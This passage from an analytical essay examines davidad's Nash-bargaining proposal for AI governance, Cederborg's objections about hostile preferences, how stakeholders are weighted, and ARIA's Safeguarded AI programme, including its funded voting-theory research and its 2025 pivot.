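davidad has a partial defence, because he asks only to come "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements. Somebody would then have to decide whose losses to disregard. Cederborg argues that leaving people out of the test is dangerous too, because the test was what protected them. He gives the example of Bob, who wants to hurt the half of humanity he considers heretics, and Dave, an altruist who wants people to have the best lives possible on average. If only Bob and Dave count, every Pareto improvement makes life much better for the other half and much worse for the heretics. If the world without superintelligence is bad for everyone, the heretics' lives could get very bad before Dave would refuse.

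How worrying this is depends on whether the safety constraints are fixed before the bargaining starts. If they are, a ban on violating people's boundaries would forbid torturing heretics, whatever Bob and Dave agreed. But the ban might still leave gaps. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, makes the heretic care about them as much as possible, and then tortures those minds. A constraint would have to protect the new minds as well as the citizens.

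### Leaving out preferences about other people

Cederborg's own fix is to give people influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, a feature he calls Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence. In his modified version of Parliamentarian CEV, the AI considers a preference about Steve only if it is a concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. Gregg's wish to see Steve suffer meets neither condition, so it can't block a deal or serve as a threat.

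This seems a promising way to deal with Gregg, though Cederborg admits that it is underspecified. One difficulty is deciding which preferences are about Steve. If B wants A's farmers to stop draining the river, that is partly a preference about A's farmers, who may well not approve of the AI considering it. People can also dispute what counts as "concern for well-being", since some fanatics sincerely believe that punishment saves a heretic's soul. And some conflicts involve no preferences about people. If two believers of different faiths each accept an AI only if it restores the same holy site to their own faith, their vetoes together rule out every AI.

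A simpler alternative is to ignore all preferences about other people's lives. Gregg and Jeff would lose their vetoes, but the solver would also ignore Dave's altruism and parents' wishes for their children. Cederborg's exception for well-being is better, even though somebody has to judge which preferences qualify.

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends the objection to any AI that does what a group wants. He had already argued in his comments to davidad that such an AI would be worse than extinction, in expectation, for an individual with no special influence over the project. That claim is much stronger than his examples can support. Someone with no control over other people's wishes may still do well if most of those wishes are kind or indifferent. Under davidad's clarified rule, Steve can also veto any outcome that leaves him worse off than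 he would be without superintelligence, but the rule has the drawback of giving everyone else the same veto.

### Who gets a seat, and how much it counts

Countries are less likely than individuals to hold Gregg's views, so the bargain would be easier if governments took part on behalf of their citizens. But the citizens would then lose their individual vetoes. Kolly and Segerie raise this problem when they criticise the plan's "political bargain". They ask who the stakeholders would be, and list candidates including countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and people from the future. They also ask how to represent and weight the stakeholders, and how to evaluate what each gains or loses in each scenario.

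Bargaining theory has a standard way to include weights, but it does not provide the numbers. Each gain gets an exponent:

maximise (u_A − d_A)^w_A × (u_B − d_B)^w_B

Doubling A's weight squares A's gain in the score. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), policy S then scores 7² × 5.5 = 269.5 and Q scores 5² × 8 = 200. No lottery scores higher than S, so A gets 7 instead of 5.7, and B gets 5.5 instead of 7.125.

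A could get the same result without asking for more weight if its northern and southern provinces joined the talks as two separate parties with identical preferences, because the product would then contain A's gain twice. A would gain even more under davidad's random dictator, because its provinces would also win the draw two times out of three. The disagreement point would move from (5, 5) to about (6.67, 3.33), and the solver would pick S with probability 77 per cent and P with probability 23 per cent. A would get about 7.68 instead of 6.2, and B about 4.26 instead of 6.5.

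Weighting by population stops this, provided that the weights also apply to the draw. The two halves of a divided country would then together count for as much as the whole. Religions and companies are harder to weight, because their members are also citizens of countries. A Catholic engineer in Brazil might have a say through the government, the Church and an employer, while a subsistence farmer there has a say through one of these at most.

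A commenter on Arbital points out that many people would dispute giving every living person equal weight, even though it is the obvious fair choice. The rich might want weight to follow current influence, and traditionalists might want to include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter also notes that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to avoid conflict, it seems more natural to give each of them enough influence to keep them from defecting.

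This is a serious problem for davidad, who wants the bargain both to be fair to all citizens and to persuade the people racing to build AI to join a coalition. Giving a front-runner extra weight might persuade it to join, but would reward it for having raced. He concedes that the plan requires "saying something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders", and suggests citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. An assembly of ordinary people would be a sensible way to represent a country, since its members could study the proposed policies before recording their preferences, but it would not settle how much weight that country should get relative to another country or an AI company.

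Animals and future people cannot negotiate. Yudkowsky would base CEV only on people alive now, including young children and uncontacted tribes. He argues that people who care about animals can use some of their influence to protect them, and that if caring about animals is right, extrapolation will reveal it.

The second argument doesn't carry over to davidad's plan, which uses the wishes people can state today. If those wishes don't include the welfare of animals, the bargain probably won't protect them, unless the impersonal measure of well-being that davidad also wants to satisfy counts their suffering. The first argument works only if the solver counts preferences about others' lives, so a blanket rule against such preferences would leave animals with no one to represent them in the bargain. Future people have the same problem. Running each policy for only a week would reduce it, because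 people born later could join later bargains, but those bargains couldn't restore a species or an aquifer destroyed under an earlier one.

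## Prototypes and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2023 the people around davidad hoped to work out the bargaining within a few years. Kolly and Segerie set out a four-stage roadmap that began with small research projects and ended with an international consortium by 2029. In the third stage, by 2028 at the latest, AI companies would formally agree to invest more in the plan, but only after someone had "fleshed out the bargaining mechanism (a bit like the S-process)".

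The S-process is a method for recommending charitable grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, recommenders state how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, funders state how much they would defer to each recommender, and they can simulate the resulting grants and revise their numbers.

Stakeholders in a bargain would also benefit from seeing what their numbers lead to. But according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the S-process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited about. That makes sense for a budget, which people can divide among their favourites, whereas a river basin gets only one policy. The bargaining solver should avoid a policy that one country loves and the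 other hates.

### The prototype

In May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad and Segerie, published a roadmap for building a small version of the architecture. They wanted to start with decisions that need no advanced AI, such as participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. In participatory budgeting, an option is any way of dividing a fixed budget among a list of proposals.

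The simplest prototype would hardly need a world-model. A few experts could predict the effects of each budget, or residents could judge the budgets directly. Residents would tell the software which features of a budget they cared about, and it would turn each feature into a formula. For fairness, it might use the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Residents would then set the weight of each feature with sliders and watch the ranking of sample budgets change.

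Nash bargaining was the last of the nine projects on the list. davidad had already written code for two parties, with the random dictator as the disagreement point, and the team wanted to extend it to more parties. For budgets, the code could search the options directly, because a blend of two affordable budgets is also an affordable budget. A blend of two dam policies might make no sense, so the roadmap has a two-stage method for such cases. The solver first lists the Pareto-optimal options, or a representative sample of them, and then chooses each one's probability to maximise Nash's product. The 60–40 lottery between S and Q in the river basin comes from the same kind of calculation.

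About two years later, Segerie reviewed the post he had written with Kolly and called the lack of prototyping "concerning". He had heard that people at the AI Objectives Institute, which had planned the prototype, had tried something, but he knew of nothing public. He did not recommend more "safe by design" research to policymakers, mainly because of the missing prototypes. Another reviewer wanted minimal prototypes because he expected them to fail and thought it better to find out early.

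The bargaining step probably did not cause the delay. Bargaining among a few parties over a short list of budgets is a small optimisation problem, and davidad had the two-party version running before the roadmap came out. Segerie's explanation was that davidad had skipped the early stages when ARIA hired him and would probably carry them out there.

### From a plan for the planet to a power grid

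The ARIA programme aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. This was a much smaller goal than the decades-long policy davidad had imagined in 2022. Stakeholders would agree on safety specifications and acceptable risks for that application. Defending humanity against rogue AIs was now only an eventual use of the technology.

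In davidad's first thesis for the programme, the bargaining took place in TA2.4, the "sociotechnical gate". Groups of stakeholders would deliberate about risks, researchers would suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions", and each deployment would require a go/no-go decision, much like the final vote in the original plan. He included this because he thought a method for making AI obey any specification is dangerous if the people the AI affects had no say in the specification.

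Later in 2024, Dalrymple moved this work to a new part, TA1.4. The change mattered because TA2 was to be a single organisation working under tight security, while TA1 would publish its results. He expected several academic groups to study the social questions openly. Open study seems right, since few stakeholders would trust a bargaining rule they could not inspect.

The narrower aim also makes it easier to choose a disagreement point. davidad wanted application areas where people already had some way of managing things, so that they could compare the new system with the existing one. If a grid operator, its suppliers and its customers fail to agree, the present control system can keep running, so they don't need a hypothetical disagreement point such as a random dictator or a world without superintelligence. But a successful bargain over a power grid would be weak evidence that rival governments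 could reach one over the most powerful AI in the world.

### Nash equilibrium and Nash bargaining

davidad's theses also mention a "cooperative Nash equilibrium" among AI developers, which is a different idea from Nash bargaining. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The concept describes what parties might do without a binding agreement, whereas Nash's bargaining rule picks the terms of an agreement.

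Suppose two developers each get 5 if both use only AI with safety guarantees and 3 if both race. A developer that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Neither has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it has a second equilibrium in which both race because each expects the other to. If racing alone gave a developer 6 instead, each would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If each preferred both racing to both holding back, they would be in deadlock.

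davidad's simplified model puts developers in one of these situations depending on how long the safe route takes and how much money it makes along the way. He estimated that people saw the safe route as taking 30 years and earning 3 per cent of what unconstrained AI could earn, which means deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would make it a stag hunt. Bargaining could still affect the result, because a developer that got less than 4 from the agreement in the example would do better by racing alone.

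### What ARIA asked researchers to solve

In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for two to six teams to work on TA1.4 for up to 18 months. ARIA's call for proposals gives two examples of technical questions about bargaining.

The first is how to combine reach-avoid specifications, which require a system to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. The upstream country might want a full reservoir by June without flooding a town, and the downstream country might want its fields watered by June without the river falling below two metres. There may be no trajectory that meets all four requirements. ARIA therefore asked for ways to merge the specifications into one score, which would have to rank, for example, watering the fields a week late against letting the river run low for a day.

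The second question is how to use multi-objective reinforcement learning to explore the Pareto frontier and find, "in a reasonable number of iterations", the policy that the bargaining rule would choose. Fewer iterations would save a lot of computing time.

ARIA did not choose between merging specifications into one score and exploring the frontier. With a merged score, stakeholders would have to compromise before training, while exploring the frontier would let them wait until afterwards, as davidad originally intended.

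According to ARIA's list of funded teams, the money went to Cullen O'Keefe for work on law-following AI; Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe on formal models of society; Alex Petropoulos on the governance of AI research organisations; Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang on privacy-preserving verification; Markus Brill on aggregating safety preferences; and Aviv Ovadya on deliberative AI specifications. Brill's project is the closest to the bargaining solver. Ovadya's, at the AI & Democracy Foundation, concerns another question in the call: how representative groups of people can deliberate about what an AI must and must not do.

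### Brill's project uses vetoes

Brill's team turned to voting theory. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, given its members' views of each one. Every voter gives each option a utility and sets a threshold above which options are acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, which may be empty or include everything, and somebody else chooses from it later.

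They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve of it, it is disproportionately bad for a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For protecting minorities they adapt a rule that Hervé Moulin proposed in the early 1980s, and call the result the Disapproval Veto Core. Suppose there are n voters. A group S can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and

share of options that everyone in S prefers to it > 1 − |S|/n

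where |S| is the size of the group. For example, say 100 people are judging ten rules for operating a dam, and 22 of them live just below it. Those 22 can block a rule they all disapprove of if there are at least eight others that they all like better. In effect, 22 per cent of the people can veto about 22 per cent of the options. Moulin had shown that no rule can give every group more than this without sometimes excluding everything.

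Dong and colleagues prove that the Disapproval Veto Core is a minimum, in that any rule must exclude at least everything it excludes if the rule can name a group responsible for each exclusion and meets four conditions. The main condition applies when an electorate is split into two camps with opposite rankings. In that case, a minority that disapproves of every option must be able to block its worst ones, in proportion to its size. Another condition is that a group's power to block an option depends only on its own members' views.

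This rule can permit options that almost nobody likes if the opponents disagree about what would be better. Doubling everyone's veto power would guarantee that at least half the voters support each permitted option, but it would also let 10 per cent of people veto 20 per cent of the options. The researchers instead propose the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which divides the size of the opposing group by the number of people who approve of the option, rather than by the number of voters. If 60 people approve of a dam rule, the 22 opponents need to agree on only seven better ones. If an option has more opponents than supporters, the opponents can block it without agreeing on an alternative.

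A small group gains little from this change. Among 100 people, a group of 10 can be sure of vetoing about 11 per cent of the options, and a group of 40 about 67 per cent.

To deal with clearly better options, Dong and colleagues add a filter based on pairwise majority comparisons. A voter counts as favouring one option over another if they approve of only that option, or if they disapprove of both but prefer it. If any options have everyone's approval, the filter removes all the others. Combining the filter with the Approval-Weighted Veto Core satisfies all three principles.

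The researchers tested the rules on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, simple majority approval permitted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core. In 52, the Disapproval Veto Core permitted an answer that fewer than half the voters approved. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core did neither in any of the five datasets, as the theorems guarantee.

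These are not bargaining solutions, because they have no disagreement point, do not multiply the stakeholders' gains together, and do not choose a policy. But they could fill a gap in davidad's plan. If stakeholders must fix the safety constraints before the solver runs, they need a fair way to do it. A veto rule could exclude unacceptable policies, and Nash's rule could then choose among the rest.

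Proportional vetoes also prevent the deadlock that Cederborg described, because Gregg and Jeff, as two people out of eight billion, could block almost nothing. But a persecuted minority would also have little power to block options. If 1 per cent of people would suffer terribly under 5 per cent of the options, they can be sure of blocking only about the worst fifth of those options, and need other voters' help to block the rest.

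The outcome also depends on which options are on the menu. If someone added ten terrible rules to the ten for the dam, the 22 people living below it would use up their veto on the new ones and could no longer block the rules they feared at first. The paper assumes that voters are truthful and leaves their incentives to future research.

### Finding a deal from yes-or-no answers

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), another ARIA-funded paper, comes closer to bargaining. It assumes that each stakeholder has a private minimum utility they will accept, which might be what they get from the current system. An algorithm proposes lotteries over the available options, and stakeholders answer only yes or no. The algorithm must find a lottery that everyone accepts or prove that none exists.

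Suppose both countries in the river basin insist on an expected utility of at least 6. Neither S nor Q gives both countries that much, but a lottery between them does if it selects S with a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. The algorithm could stop at any of these lotteries, whereas Nash's rule, with 6 as each country's disagreement utility, would choose the one that gives S a probability of 65 per cent. The algorithm shows that a deal is possible but doesn't determine how the countries should share the gains.

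Its advantage is that it needs much less information. It works out a stakeholder's requirements in detail only when that stakeholder rejects the current proposal. A randomised version can skip most stakeholders when there are very many of them and few options. The number of questions must still grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, because any of them might object.

If no lottery satisfies everyone, the obvious fallback is to find one that satisfies as many people as possible. Choo and colleagues show that this is NP-hard even when the algorithm knows everybody's preferences, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. This is a problem for one natural reading of davidad's wish to come "as close as possible" to a Pareto improvement.

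### The pivot

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its search for an organisation to run TA2, shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that frontier AI had improved faster than he expected and that many of the abilities the TA2 team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team no longer seemed worth the money. He wanted to build better tools for mathematical assurance instead, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He did not mention bargaining.

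The cancellation left the bargaining work with fewer users. ARIA had hoped that TA1.4 teams would give TA2 mathematical specifications for its verification systems and decision-making procedures for its bylaws. TA2 was also supposed to develop the methods for training policies, and a bargaining solver needs policies to choose from.

davidad stayed on as Technical Advisor when Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as Programme Director. Ammann's May 2026 thesis moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on davidad's approach less likely than before, which makes his cooperative equilibrium a more distant hope.

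The new thesis keeps TA1.4 and the phrase "quantitative bargaining solutions". Ammann wants methods that work even with partial or uncertain information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk, which is more realistic than the complete table of utilities in the original plan. But the programme's new focus leaves less to bargain over. People who share a power grid may disagree about who should lose electricity first, but hardly anyone affected by a firewall wants it to let intruders in.

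ARIA had planned a second phase of TA1.4, with £1 million to evaluate the technology's effects on society, and expected to invite proposals around late 2026. Ammann's thesis leaves out this phase and describes the tooling work, which includes TA1.4, as fully funded. In late November 2026, ARIA's programme page listed no call for second-phase proposals. ARIA may still open one, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which would leave little time for the work.
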